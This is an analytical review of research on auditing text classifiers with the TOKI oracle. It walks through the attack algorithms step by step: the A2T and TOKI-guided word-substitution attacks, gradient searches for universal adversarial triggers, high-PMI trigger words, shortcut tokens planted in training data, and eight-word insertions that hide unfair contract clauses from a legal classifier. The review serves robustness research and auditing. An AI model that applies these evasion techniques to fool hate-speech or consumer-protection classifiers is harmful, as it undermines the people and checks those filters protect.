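- Film reviews and newsgroup posts (358 predictions). Crowdworkers had seen each text with the top words highlighted, guessed the classifier's output and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A confident correct guess counts as "trustworthy". A confident wrong guess, or a correct guess with low confidence, counts as "untrustworthy".
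- CAMS (1,945 predictions on social media posts about mental health) and HateXplain (3,306 on hate speech). Annotators had already marked the words that justify each label. A prediction counts as trustworthy if at least half of the words in its explanation are among the marked ones.
- Six public models (245 predictions). Three trained participants guessed the class of each text, looked at the model's prediction and its LIME explanation, and judged whether the prediction was trustworthy. They started with 1,000 predictions, and the researchers kept those that both the model and the participants got right.

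The July 2025 version of the study adds a set of software issue reports, which brings the total to about 8,000 predictions by 11 models.

Some of these labels measure whether a stranger can guess the classifier's output from the highlighted words, while others measure whether those words match an annotator's selection. In every set, the label describes an explanation, which may not match what the classifier relied on. If LIME wrongly reports that a classifier relied on "slow", the participants will approve of the word, TOKI's output will agree with their judgment, and the benchmark will count this as a success.

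### Results

About 62% of the CAMS predictions are trustworthy, and at least 87% in every other set. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the human label, is therefore a poor guide, since an oracle that always answered "trustworthy" would do well without detecting anything. Two other measures are more informative. Specificity is the share of untrustworthy predictions that the oracle catches. Sensitivity is the share of trustworthy predictions that it correctly passes, and the G-mean combines the two:

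G-mean = √(sensitivity × specificity).

An oracle that always answers "trustworthy" has a specificity of 0, so its G-mean is 0 as well.

The table shows the preprint's results with LIME explanations. The confidence baseline labels a prediction trustworthy if the classifier's own probability is at least 0.9. The version without keywords compares the explanation's words directly with the class name.

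| Test set | Untrustworthy | Accuracy, always "trustworthy" | Accuracy, TOKI | Specificity, TOKI | G-mean, TOKI | G-mean, confidence | G-mean, no keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and newsgroups | 47 of 358 | 86.9% | 93.0% | 63.8% | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| CAMS | 739 of 1,945 | 62.0% | 87.8% | 77.5% | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| HateXplain | 304 of 3,306 | 90.8% | 93.3% | 66.1% | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
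| Six public models | 19 of 245 | 92.2% | 92.2% | 73.7% | 0.83 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

On the six public models, TOKI is only as accurate as always answering "trustworthy", and on the software issue reports it is less accurate (95.8% against about 98%). The G-means are a better measure of what it adds. TOKI catches 64% to 78% of the untrustworthy predictions in the four sets, while passing at least 94% of the trustworthy ones.

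The reported rates imply that 89% of TOKI's warnings are correct on CAMS, 79% on the reviews and newsgroups, and 63% on HateXplain. On the six public models, TOKI caught 14 of the 19 untrustworthy predictions but also flagged 14 trustworthy ones, so half of its warnings were false alarms. With only 19 untrustworthy predictions, the 95% confidence interval for the share it catches is wide, from about one half to nine tenths.

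The results do not support the abstract's claim that TOKI is 142% more accurate than the confidence baseline. TOKI's accuracy averages about 0.92 over the five sets and the baseline's about 0.77, a relative improvement of about 20%. The largest improvement on any one set is 46%, on HateXplain.

The better-supported finding is that a model's confidence is a poor guide to whether its prediction is trustworthy. Depending on the set, between 6% and 29% of predictions with a probability above 0.8 were untrustworthy. On the six public models, the baseline detected 2 of the 19 untrustworthy cases.

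The keyword lists account for most of TOKI's success. Without them, the oracle passed only 40% of the trustworthy predictions on the six public models, 34% on CAMS, 21% on the reviews and newsgroups, and 1.4% on HateXplain. It rejected so many because many words that justify a label are not close enough to the label's name.

Some of the margin may come from tuning. Tung and colleagues chose both the clustering distance of 0.3 and the baseline's cut-off of 0.9 after measuring the G-mean on the benchmark itself. The best distance varied between 0.2 and 0.4 depending on the models, and above 0.6 performance fell sharply because TOKI treated every word as a keyword. Someone applying TOKI to a new classifier would have no labelled predictions to tune it on, so their results would probably be somewhat worse.

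### What a verdict costs

TOKI is slow when it uses LIME on transformers, the type of neural network that includes BERT. The total times Tung and colleagues report, divided by the number of predictions, come to 98 seconds per verdict on the six public models, 115 on CAMS and 141 on HateXplain. Building the keyword lists for the six public models took about 13 days. Only the small networks in the reviews and newsgroups set were fast, at 3 seconds per verdict. The transformer times do not support the paper's description of TOKI as efficient and lightweight enough to run in live systems.

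The true time per verdict may be lower. The researchers ran each experiment ten times on one laptop, and at these rates ten full runs with LIME would have taken about nine months. They may have reused the explanations, or the times may be totals over the ten runs. If they are totals, a verdict would take 10 to 14 seconds, which might be fast enough for an overnight audit but not for a filter that has to handle messages as they arrive.

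Nearly all of this time is spent on LIME, which runs the classifier 5,000 times per text. Word omission cut the reported time on HateXplain to 1.5 seconds per verdict, but the G-mean fell from 0.80 to 0.70. On the other two datasets where the researchers tried omission, it fell from 0.79 to 0.61 and from 0.85 to 0.73. Gradients did worse, with G-means between 0.55 and 0.60. The gradient result for HateXplain contains an error, because the printed sensitivity and specificity imply an accuracy of about 42%, but the preprint gives 68.4%.

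### Do explanations find the words a classifier uses?

An explanation is plausible if its words look like good reasons to a person, and faithful if they are the words the classifier used. TOKI tests plausibility and assumes faithfulness. Tung and colleagues list this among the threats to their results and respond that they tried three explanation methods. But all three could miss the same word, and the comparison only shows which method agrees best with human labels. A method could score well in that comparison by favouring words that people find sensible.

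Testing faithfulness requires knowing in advance which words a classifier relies on. To ensure this, Bastings and colleagues took two sets of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments, and added examples containing made-up tokens that determined the label. In the simplest version, one token meant label 0 and another meant label 1. In one harder version, a token counted only if a second was also present, and in another, the label depended on the order of two tokens. Models trained on this data correctly labelled at least 99.7% of new texts with planted tokens, while models that had never seen the tokens scored 50%. The planted tokens must therefore have been the most important words in those texts, and a faithful method should rank them first.

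The table shows the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top, as a range across the datasets. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text word by word.

| Method | BERT, one token | BERT, two tokens | LSTM, one token | LSTM, two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, 3,000 copies | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |
| Gradient, length | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
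| Gradient, average | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |

LIME is a reasonable choice for TOKI on this evidence. It almost always found single words in both kinds of model, though it often missed one word of a pair. Its score for single tokens in the Wikipedia comments fell from 0.98 to 0.67 on BERT when it used 100 copies instead of 1,000. Replacing hidden words with a placeholder worked better on average than deleting them. Bastings and colleagues did not test word omission.

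For BERT, gradient length was the best method, while the average of the same gradients was among the worst. On the Wikipedia comments, finding all the planted tokens would have meant reading the top 43 to 74 words ranked by average, but only the top one or two ranked by length. TOKI's poor results with gradients may therefore reflect how each word's gradient was reduced to a single number. But simply switching to lengths would also count words that are evidence against the prediction, because TOKI's totals rely on the sign of each score and lengths have no sign.

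Planted tokens are an easy test, since they never occur in ordinary text and always predict the label. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, used actors' names as a more realistic clue. They inserted one actor's name into positive film reviews and another's into negative ones, in only 0.3% of 24,862 training reviews, and trained the language model GPT-2 to classify the reviews. Putting the "negative" actor into positive test reviews cut accuracy from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative ones cut it from 70% to 33%. Some effect remained even when each name appeared a third as often and a fifth of the reviews containing it had the opposite label.

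TOKI's keyword stage can easily miss words this rare. For each of the six public models, TOKI explained a random sample of 2,000 training texts, which would contain only about six reviews with one of these names. TOKI could still catch a name when checking a new review, but only if the explanation ranks the name highly and the nearest word in the pool is a non-keyword.

Eshuijs and colleagues also found that a few of the model's attention heads, components that pass information between words, responded to the names and pushed the output towards a label. Their new explanation method traces these heads' contributions back to individual words. Unlike LIME or omission, it requires access to the model's internals.

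The most discouraging evidence comes from image models. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained models on X-rays and dog photographs to rely on a planted signal, which was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. Gradient-based explanations usually highlighted the tag or the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but did not reliably reveal the blur. They also highlighted the tag in models that did not use it.

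In a further experiment, 200 participants rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who did not know about the planted signal did not clearly reject the faulty models, whichever explanation method they used. Participants who saw gradient heat maps gave the faulty models a median rating of 3, even when the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. When participants were warned, only a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance led them to reject the faulty models.

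These results may be too pessimistic for text. A word in a list is easier to notice than a blur in an image, and TOKI compares the words with the class name, so nobody has to guess the spurious word in advance. It can also examine thousands of texts, so it is more likely to find one that contains the word. The problem of false alarms is harder to dismiss, because TOKI cannot detect when an explanation highlights a word that the classifier ignores. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also disputed the general conclusion. It proposed another way to compare explanation methods when the spurious signal is unknown, and concluded that some of them may be effective.

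Newer tests give mixed results. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used 100 pairs of texts that differed by one small edit to test whether importance scores identified what had changed. The scores were for features inside a language model rather than for words. SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of other features, ranked the changed features above random ones 79% of the time when the edit inserted something. When the edit removed something, SHAP did so 52% of the time, which is barely better than guessing.

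*Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tests attribution methods without human-marked words, on the grounds that human intuition should not influence a test of what the model does. It hides the words that a method ranks highest and uses a second language model to fill the gaps so that the classifier changes its answer. The fewer words it needs to hide, the more faithful the ranking. By this reasoning, agreement with the human-marked words in CAMS and HateXplain is not evidence that a ranking is faithful.

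An auditor can check a suspicious word without relying on an explanation. Before editing any texts, UNMASK runs a quick screen on examples that contain a pattern but lack the label linked to it. For the word "cable", these would be positive reviews that mention a cable. If the classifier wrongly labels them negative more often than it does positive reviews without the word, and the difference is statistically significant, the word remains a suspect. The screen needs only labelled texts and the classifier's predictions. It cannot prove that the word itself causes the errors, because reviews that mention cables may differ in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava therefore follow it with edits that remove the pattern. TOKI's highest-scoring non-keywords would be a sensible list to start from.

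## Choosing replacement words by their correlation with a class

Tung and colleagues also used TOKI's word lists to build an attack, to show that somebody could change a classifier's predictions by exploiting the faults TOKI is designed to detect. They modified A2T, an existing word-substitution attack that takes its replacement words from a general list of near-synonyms. The TOKI-guided attack instead uses words that influenced the classifier's own predictions, and picks them by how strongly each is tied to a class.

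### How A2T works

Yoo and Qi (2021), in *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models*, designed A2T (short for "Attacking to Training") to produce adversarial examples quickly enough to train a model on them. Trying every possible edit is out of the question. If each of the N words in a text has M possible replacements, there are (M + 1)^N − 1 altered versions, which for ten words with 20 replacements each is about 17 trillion. A2T instead works through the text one word at a time:

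1. It ranks the words by how sensitive the classifier's loss is to each of them.
2. It takes the top-ranked word and looks up its 20 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted embedding.
3. It discards the neighbours that break a constraint.
4. It runs the classifier on each remaining version of the text and keeps the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability.
5. If the predicted label has changed, it stops. Otherwise it keeps the swap and moves on to the next word.

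For a ten-word text, this takes at most about 200 runs of the classifier.

The ranking in step 1 uses the formula

I(xᵢ) = ‖ ∇_{eᵢ} L(θ, x, y) ‖₁.

Here eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th word, and L is the loss of a model with parameters θ on the text x with correct label y. The double bars with a subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values, so the formula adds up how steeply the loss changes with each number in the word's embedding. When BERT splits a word into pieces, A2T averages the scores of the pieces.

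Because the formula ignores signs, a word can rank high even if it already makes the correct label less likely. The score also measures sensitivity to a change in the word, not the word's present contribution. In a network that first averages the embeddings of all n words into one vector m, the gradient for every word is (1/n) ∂L/∂m, so all the words get the same score and the ranking is useless. Transformers combine words in more complicated ways, so the words' scores differ.

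The formula is faster than ranking words by deletion. Yoo and Qi timed attacks on 1,000 film reviews against a BERT classifier. TextFooler, an earlier attack that ranks words by deletion, took 17.3 seconds per review. Switching it to gradient ranking cut this to 8.8 seconds. A2T took 6.0 seconds, partly because it uses a smaller model to compare sentences.

Four constraints limit what A2T may change:

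- The new word must be the same part of speech as the old one.
- The embeddings of the two words must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.
- The whole text must stay similar. DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT, turns the original and the altered text into one list of numbers each, and the cosine similarity of the two lists must be at least 0.9.
- At most 10% of the words may change.

The last limit is looser in the software than in the paper. TextAttack's A2T recipe, the ready-made version in the library, always allows at least four changes. According to TextAttack's documentation, a 20-word text would otherwise allow only two. The minimum applies to any text of up to 40 words, so A2T can replace a fifth of a 20-word sentence. The recipe also prevents the attack from changing stopwords (very common words such as "the") or the same word twice.

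Tung and colleagues ran both attacks in TextAttack with A2T's default settings. In one of their examples, A2T replaced four of the 18 words in a sentence (22%).

### The TOKI-guided rule

Tung and colleagues kept A2T's overall design and replaced step 2. Their attack looks for candidates in TOKI's word pools, where each word already has an average importance score and counts as a keyword or a non-keyword. For a text that the classifier has correctly assigned to class c, the procedure is:

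```
rank the words of the text by gradient, as A2T does
for each word w, from the highest rank down:
    if w is related to c:
        candidates = keywords of c that are similar to w
                     and have a low average importance
    otherwise:
        candidates = non-keywords of other classes that are similar to w
                     and have a high average importance
    discard the candidates that break a constraint
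    keep the version that gives c the lowest probability
    stop if the predicted label has changed
```

The "if" branch is a keyword swap, which weakens a valid clue. The "otherwise" branch is a non-keyword swap, which adds a spurious clue for another class.

In the fan review, the keyword swap of "works" for "runs" lowered the linear classifier's score from +0.3 to −0.5. A non-keyword swap could replace "came" in "it came with a cable", which has nothing to do with sentiment and has a weight of zero. Suppose "arrived" has a weight of −0.6 because customers in the training data mostly mentioned delivery when it went wrong. Replacing only "came" with "arrived" then lowers the score from +0.3 to −0.3. Either swap alone makes the prediction negative, and together they lower the score to −1.1, which corresponds to a 0.25 probability that the review is positive.

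Tung and colleagues do not give a cut-off for "low" or "high" importance, or a formula for trading importance off against similarity. The averages can also mislead, because a rare word's score may come from only one or two explanations. And each explanation lists only the most influential words, typically the top ten, so in long texts it would rarely include a synonym that hardly affects the classifier, even though such a synonym would be ideal for a keyword swap.

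The attack also cannot reproduce the insertions of "back", "through" and "anything" that motivated the study. Its rule only replaces existing words, although Tung and colleagues describe the attack as injecting unrelated words. Under A2T's default settings, it cannot replace stopwords either. The attack could therefore miss a classifier's reliance on "the" or "through". To look for this reliance, a tester would have to add a step that inserts high-scoring non-keywords.

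### What the attacker needs to know

A2T needs the model's gradients, which usually means white-box access. The TOKI-guided version also needs labelled training texts, an explanation for each text the classifier labels correctly, and several sets of word embeddings. Generating the explanations takes the most time.

A developer auditing their own classifier already has the model and the data. The lists take a long time to build, but the developer can reuse them for every text they test. The importance scores are specific to one model, so the developer has to recompute them after retraining.

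These requirements are a serious obstacle for an outsider, though some have substitutes. LIME needs only the classifier's outputs, and an outsider can rank words by deleting them one at a time instead of using gradients. They could build the pools from public texts similar to the training data. But explaining 2,000 texts with LIME at 5,000 runs each takes ten million queries, which the owner of an online service would probably notice. Tung and colleagues did not test a black-box version, so their success rates apply to an attacker with full access.

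### One swap instead of two

In the example that Tung and colleagues explain in most detail, the classifier labelled a text positive mainly because of "entertaining" and "unbelievable". A2T first replaced "entertaining" with "fun", which left the label unchanged, and then replaced "unbelievable" with "extraordinary". Together, these swaps weakened the positive clues enough for "awfully", which the classifier treated as negative, to change the prediction. The TOKI-guided attack needed only one swap, replacing "entertaining" with "humorous", a positive keyword with a low importance score.

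Yoo and Qi's algorithm, A2T, uses meaning to list candidate replacements, then runs the classifier on each one and keeps the most damaging. Tung and colleagues are therefore wrong to say that A2T needed two swaps because it chooses replacements by meaning alone. If "humorous" had been on the list for "entertaining", A2T would have found that this swap changed the label and stopped there. "Humorous" must have been missing, either because 20 other words were closer to "entertaining" or because it failed a constraint. A different list of candidates helped in this example, but a longer list of ordinary synonyms might have worked just as well.

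The study prints four more pairs of attacks:

| Original label | A2T's changes | Result | TOKI-guided change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| toxic | "religion" → "cults", "worthless" → "pointless", "deserves" → "merits", "period" → "periods" | normal | "moderate" → "mild" | normal |
| medication | "victory" → "win", "depression" → "downturn", "pain" → "grief", "moaning" → "whining" | jobs and careers | "depression" → "stressors" | jobs and careers |
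| joy | "old" → "longtime", "acceptable" → "agreeable", "dark" → "gloomy" | sadness | "acceptable" → "accepted" | love |
| negative | "despite" → "though", "message" → "messaging", "choice" → "choices", "material" → "materials" | negative (failed) | "banal" → "insipid" | positive |

The single swaps look less conspicuous than A2T's edits, although "stressors" is not a synonym of "depression". They also seem to come from both branches of the rule. "Banal" is plainly related to the negative class, so replacing it with "insipid" looks like a keyword swap. "Moderate" has no obvious link to toxicity, so replacing it with "mild" was probably a non-keyword swap that drew on the pool for normal comments. Tung and colleagues do not mark which branch produced each swap. They also picked these examples to illustrate the method, and changing only one word was not typical for long texts.

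### Results on ten datasets

Tung and colleagues attacked up to 8,000 texts from each of the ten datasets in the preprint, repeated every experiment ten times and averaged the results. The attack success rate is the share of attempted attacks that succeeded. The classifiers for the "movies" and "20news" datasets are small, simple neural networks, and the other eight are transformers.

| Dataset | Texts | Success, A2T | Success, TOKI-guided | Gain (points) | Mean changes, A2T | Mean changes, TOKI-guided |
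|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| movies (film reviews) | 728 | 99.4% | 99.4% | 0.0 | 11.53 | 11.40 |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 926 | 45.6% | 45.8% | 0.2 | 21.09 | 21.06 |
| CAMS (mental health posts) | 4,316 | 76.5% | 81.2% | 4.7 | 5.50 | 4.81 |
| HateXplain (hate speech) | 3,846 | 32.5% | 35.1% | 2.6 | 1.92 | 1.89 |
| amazon_polarity (product reviews) | 8,000 | 18.7% | 36.2% | 17.5 | 7.32 | 5.98 |
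| ag_news (news topics) | 7,600 | 15.1% | 19.2% | 4.1 | 2.67 | 2.48 |
| rotten_tomatoes (short film reviews) | 1,066 | 33.4% | 50.0% | 16.6 | 1.90 | 1.63 |
| yahoo_answers_topics (question topics) | 8,000 | 30.7% | 37.2% | 6.5 | 4.73 | 4.11 |
| imdb (film reviews) | 8,000 | 65.0% | 80.0% | 15.0 | 9.79 | 7.47 |
| emotion (short messages) | 2,000 | 51.7% | 64.3% | 12.6 | 1.24 | 1.15 |

The TOKI-guided attack did at least as well as A2T in every comparison, with an average gain of 8 points. The large gains are not due to chance in the choice of texts, because with 8,000 texts the standard error of the difference between two such rates is about 0.7 points, even if we treat the two sets of attacks as independent.

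The attack barely improved on A2T against the two simple networks. On the film reviews it had little room to improve, since A2T already succeeded on 99.4% of them. On the newsgroup posts A2T failed more than half the time, yet the gain was only 0.2 points, or about two texts. Tung and colleagues say their method achieved a higher success rate on all models, but the two attacks tied on the film reviews.

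The three largest gains, of 15 to 17.5 points, were on reviews labelled positive or negative. With only two classes, every word correlated with the other class pushes the classifier towards the same wrong label. When there are many topics, the new words may push towards several different ones and partly cancel out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the gain was also large for the "emotion" classifier, which has more than two labels.

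#### How many changes the attack saves

Tung and colleagues write that their attack needs 0.1 to 1.34 fewer changes per text than A2T. Their table shows a wider range, from 0.03 fewer on HateXplain to 2.31 fewer on imdb. The 1.34 matches the result for amazon_polarity, which has the second-largest reduction. The stated range therefore understates the attack's largest reduction and obscures how small the reduction was on HateXplain and the newsgroup posts.

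These averages are hard to compare because the two attacks succeed on different texts. On amazon_polarity, the TOKI-guided attack flipped nearly twice as many reviews as A2T. If the averages cover only successful attacks, as is usual, the TOKI-guided attack's average includes many reviews that A2T failed to flip. Those reviews are probably harder, so the reduction on a given review may be larger than the table shows. A fairer comparison would use only texts that both attacks flipped.

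On the shortest texts, there is little room to reduce the number of changes. The average for "emotion" fell from 1.24 to 1.15, and a successful attack needs at least one change.

Tung and colleagues also measured the similarity between the original and altered texts with two sentence encoders. The TOKI-guided attack scored the same as A2T or up to 0.006 higher on every measure but one. The exception was on ag_news, where it scored 0.949 with one encoder and A2T scored 0.952. An attack that changes fewer words will usually get a higher similarity score, so these figures are weak evidence that the TOKI-guided attack chooses better synonyms.

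#### How far the rates carry over

The success rates apply to particular classifiers. Yoo and Qi tested A2T on the same two sets of film reviews that Tung and colleagues call "imdb" and "rotten_tomatoes". A2T succeeded on 42.9% of imdb texts and 20.9% of rotten_tomatoes texts against Yoo and Qi's BERT models, compared with 65.0% and 33.4% against the DistilBERT models in the TOKI study. For imdb, the gap between the two studies is larger than the gain from TOKI's word lists. The settings may also have differed, since Yoo and Qi stopped each attack after 2,000 queries and TextAttack's recipe sets no such limit.

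The CAMS result also needs care because an attack makes sense only on a text that the classifier labels correctly to begin with, and this classifier is right only 39.7% of the time. If the 4,316 texts are a plain random sample, only about 1,700 of them were suitable targets, and the 81.2% describes how easily an attack changes the minority of labels that were correct.

### Which part of the method does the work?

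The TOKI-guided attack differs from A2T by taking its candidates from the word pools and selecting among them by their correlation with a class. An ablation study, which removes or replaces one part of a system at a time, could separate the effects of these changes. Tung and colleagues compared only the complete attack with A2T, so their results do not show how much of the gain comes from the correlations.

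A new source of candidates can produce a gain of this size by itself. Yoo and Qi also tested A2T-MLM, a variant of A2T in which BERT proposes words that fit the gap in the sentence. The variant uses the same ranking and search as A2T and most of the same constraints.

| Dataset and classifier | Success, A2T | Success, A2T-MLM | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, BERT | 42.9% | 76.6% | 33.7 |
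| IMDB, RoBERTa | 34.3% | 81.5% | 47.2 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BERT | 20.9% | 37.7% | 16.8 |
| Rotten Tomatoes, RoBERTa | 18.6% | 40.9% | 22.3 |
| Yelp, BERT | 25.4% | 47.1% | 21.7 |
| Yelp, RoBERTa | 19.9% | 53.2% | 33.3 |

A2T-MLM does not use correlations with a class, yet on IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes it improved on A2T by more than the TOKI-guided attack did. Part of its success is probably spurious, because a word that fits the context may not mean the same as the original. Yoo and Qi suspect that many of the swaps change the meaning of the text. They attribute A2T's low success rates to its strict constraints.

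One of those constraints, the minimum word similarity of 0.8, may not apply to the TOKI-guided attack. TextAttack's recipe applies it when taking neighbours from the counter-fitted embedding, and A2T-MLM drops it. Tung and colleagues list the constraints that their attack shares with A2T as the limit on changes, sentence similarity and part of speech, and do not mention word similarity. If words from the pools did not have to reach 0.8, their attack had more freedom than A2T and would have succeeded more often even with candidates chosen at random from the similar words in the pools. The limit might have excluded pairs such as "depression" and "stressors".

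The correlation rule also affects the attack less than it seems to. If the attack keeps A2T's search, it runs the classifier on every candidate and picks the most damaging one, so a word's importance score affects only whether it becomes a candidate. When a pool contains just a handful of words similar to the original, the search could test them all and find the best one without scores. The rule should matter most when there are many similar words and the attacker can make only a few queries. Tung and colleagues do not report the number of queries, so we can't tell whether their attack saves any.

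Six versions of the attack would be enough to separate these effects:

| Version | Candidates | Uses importance scores |
|---|---|---|
| A2T | counter-fitted neighbours | no |
| Relaxed A2T | counter-fitted neighbours, with the same word-similarity limit as the TOKI-guided attack | no |
| Pools only | the most similar words in any of TOKI's pools | no |
| Keyword swaps only | weak keywords of the same class, for related words | yes |
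| Non-keyword swaps only | strong non-keywords of other classes, for all other words | yes |
| TOKI-guided | both kinds of swap | yes |

The gap between relaxed A2T and "pools only" would measure the effect of the new source, and the further gain from the complete attack would measure that of the correlation rule. The experiment would take little programming, because TextAttack builds attacks from interchangeable parts, and Morris and colleagues list ablation studies among its intended uses. Samanta and Mehta made a simple comparison of this sort in 2017 by running their attack on film reviews with and without genre keywords.

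For an audit, the most useful of these comparisons is between keyword and non-keyword swaps, because they reveal different faults. A successful keyword swap, as with "humorous", reveals a robustness problem, because the classifier relied on a sensible word but gave too little weight to a near-synonym. Only a successful non-keyword swap points to a trustworthiness vulnerability, which Tung and colleagues designed the attack to exploit. Their success rates combine the two kinds of swap. They also do not report whether the predictions that TOKI labels untrustworthy were easier to flip than the others, which would have directly tested the link between the oracle and the attack.

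An auditor can avoid this problem by running the two kinds of swap separately and recording which word caused each label change. If a non-keyword changes the labels of many different texts, the classifier probably relies on it too heavily, and the auditor can check this with an invariance test.

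## Attacks that need one word or only the training data

A2T and the TOKI-guided attack compute new edits for each text. A universal trigger is instead a fixed word or short sequence that pushes many different texts towards one label, so an attacker can find it once and share it with people who have no access to the model. A trigger that works on thousands of texts can't depend on the details of any one of them, so it is also evidence about the model as a whole. Many triggers are words tied to a label in the training data. This is a security risk because anyone with the data can find such words by counting, while searching for triggers usually requires the model's gradients.

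### Searching for a trigger

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, devised a search on which several later studies build. It looks for the trigger t that minimises the average loss for a target label ỹ,

E_x [ L(ỹ, f(t; x)) ],

where x is a text from the dataset and "t; x" is that text with the trigger in front. The search has four steps:

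1. It puts a placeholder, the word "the", in front of every text in a batch, repeated if the trigger is to have several words.
2. It calculates the gradient ∇L of the loss with respect to the placeholder's embedding e, averaged over the batch.
3. For every word in the vocabulary, with embedding e′, it estimates how much the loss would change if that word replaced the placeholder: (e′ − e) · ∇L.
4. It runs the model with the most promising words, keeps the best one and repeats the process from there.

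Wallace and colleagues excluded sentiment words from their search for triggers on film reviews, since adding "amazing" to a negative review could legitimately change its label. The search returned the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes", which cut an LSTM's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. A one-word trigger cut it to 46% and a ten-word trigger to 13%.

One word was enough to fool a classifier on SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled entailment, neutral or contradiction. The table shows how adding a single word to the start of the second sentence affected one model.

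| Correct label | Added word | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Main wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| entailment | "nobody" | 89.5% | 0.15% | contradiction (99.43%) |
| entailment | "championship" | 89.5% | 0.06% | neutral (98.4%) |
| neutral | "nobody" | 79.7% | 8.5% | contradiction (91.5%) |
| contradiction | "joyously" | 84.8% | 70.9% | neutral (29.0%) |
| contradiction | "impress" | 84.8% | 63.8% | neutral (36.0%) |

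The search used the gradients of this model and one other. A third model, not used in the search, lost just as much accuracy on the entailment pairs, about 90 points on average.

### High-PMI words work almost as well

Wallace and colleagues then skipped the search and tried the words with the highest PMI for contradiction. On the same model, "no" cut accuracy on entailment pairs to 2.26%, "tv" to 1.45% and "naked" to 3.77%. The gradient search improved on these words by less than four points, and it also found mostly high-PMI words. All ten triggers they list for contradiction were in the top 3% of the vocabulary by PMI with that label, and "nobody" ranked first.

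A later comparison suggests that even a random word can work. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) compared searched triggers with single words that it calls random. In one case, the random word "sisters" reduced accuracy from 91.0% to 0.6%, and the searched trigger "mars" reduced it to 0.1%. In another, "rats" reduced it from 88.1% to 10.4%, and "mars" to 1.4%. But some of the random words look far from neutral, including "no", which is one of the high-PMI contradiction words, and "zombie", whose plural is one of the triggers that Wallace and colleagues found. A fair control would draw a large sample from the whole vocabulary, and only the drop in accuracy beyond that sample's average should be attributed to a word's correlation with the label.

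Some of the changed predictions may not be errors. One sentence follows from another only if the other supports everything in it. If "championship" appears in the second sentence and the first doesn't mention one, a careful reader has some reason to answer "neutral". "Nobody" could also read as a clumsy denial. Wallace and colleagues did not ask people to relabel the altered pairs. "Tv" is a better example of a spurious clue, because it denies nothing.

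### Why contradiction pairs resisted

No single word changed many predictions on contradiction pairs, and almost all the changes were to "neutral". Putting "joyously" in front reduced the share of these pairs that the model labeled "entailment" from 5.1% to 0.03%.

Wallace and colleagues suspect that word overlap causes this. Models trained on SNLI tend to answer "entailment" when the two sentences share many words. A trigger has to work on every pair, so it can't repeat the words of any particular first sentence, and if anything, adding it reduces the overlap.

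Another explanation is the logic of the task. Adding information to a sentence can mean that it no longer follows from another sentence, but if the two already contradict each other, they usually still do after the addition. Extra words can therefore move a pair from entailment towards neutral or contradiction, but seldom back. The results of the gradient search fit both explanations. Of its ten triggers aimed at entailment, only five were in the top 5% by PMI, and "conspicuous" was at the 22nd percentile, so the search apparently found few words that the models treat as strong signs of entailment.

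Longer triggers lower accuracy further. *Universal Adversarial Attacks with Natural Triggers for Text Classification* (Song, Yu and colleagues, 2020) used a text generator to find eight-word triggers that resemble ordinary English. These cut accuracy to 0% on entailment pairs, 3.3% on neutral pairs and 26.8% on contradictions. Eight-word triggers from the original search lowered accuracy on contradictions to 23.0%. The results for fluent triggers are harder to interpret because a fluent trigger can change a pair's correct label. The trigger for neutral pairs was "the man drowned in hospital and died in", and a second sentence that opens this way contradicts most everyday scenes.

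Correlation explains much less in reading comprehension, where a model extracts the answer to a question from a paragraph. Wallace and colleagues added a false answer to each paragraph and surrounded it with trigger words. For "who" questions, the model gave the false answer 13.8% of the time without trigger words, 25.5% with the best combination of high-PMI words, and 48.3% with words from the gradient search. For "why" questions, the high-PMI words did not work at all, while words from the gradient search succeeded 31.6% of the time.

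### Disguising unfair contract clauses

Xu, Broda and colleagues compared the same two sources of trigger words on a classifier that flags clauses unfair to consumers in the terms of service of online platforms. Companies have a motive to word unfair clauses so that the classifier misses them. The researchers trained LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT for legal text, on clauses from 40 contracts, then inserted eight words into the unfair clauses of 20 others.

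| Eight words inserted | What the attacker needs | Accuracy on unfair clauses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.1% |
| Highest PMI with "fair" | training data | about 76% |
| Highest LMI with "fair" | training data | about 60% |
| Gradient search, most word fragments excluded | gradients and sample clauses | 13.9% to 22.6% |
| Gradient search, fragments allowed | gradients and sample clauses | 12.8% to 19.2% |

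The ranges cover insertion at the beginning, middle and end of the clause, and the beginning always worked best. With fragments allowed, the trigger for the middle reduced the figure to 16.9%. The study gives 80.1% as both the accuracy and the F1 score, which also counts false alarms, so the starting figure may not be a plain detection rate.

The LMI words caused a drop of about 20 points, roughly a third of the drop from the gradient search. Three words from the search did about as much harm as all eight LMI words. But on SNLI, choosing words by counting worked nearly as well as the search, so how much of a weakness correlation explains depends heavily on the task.

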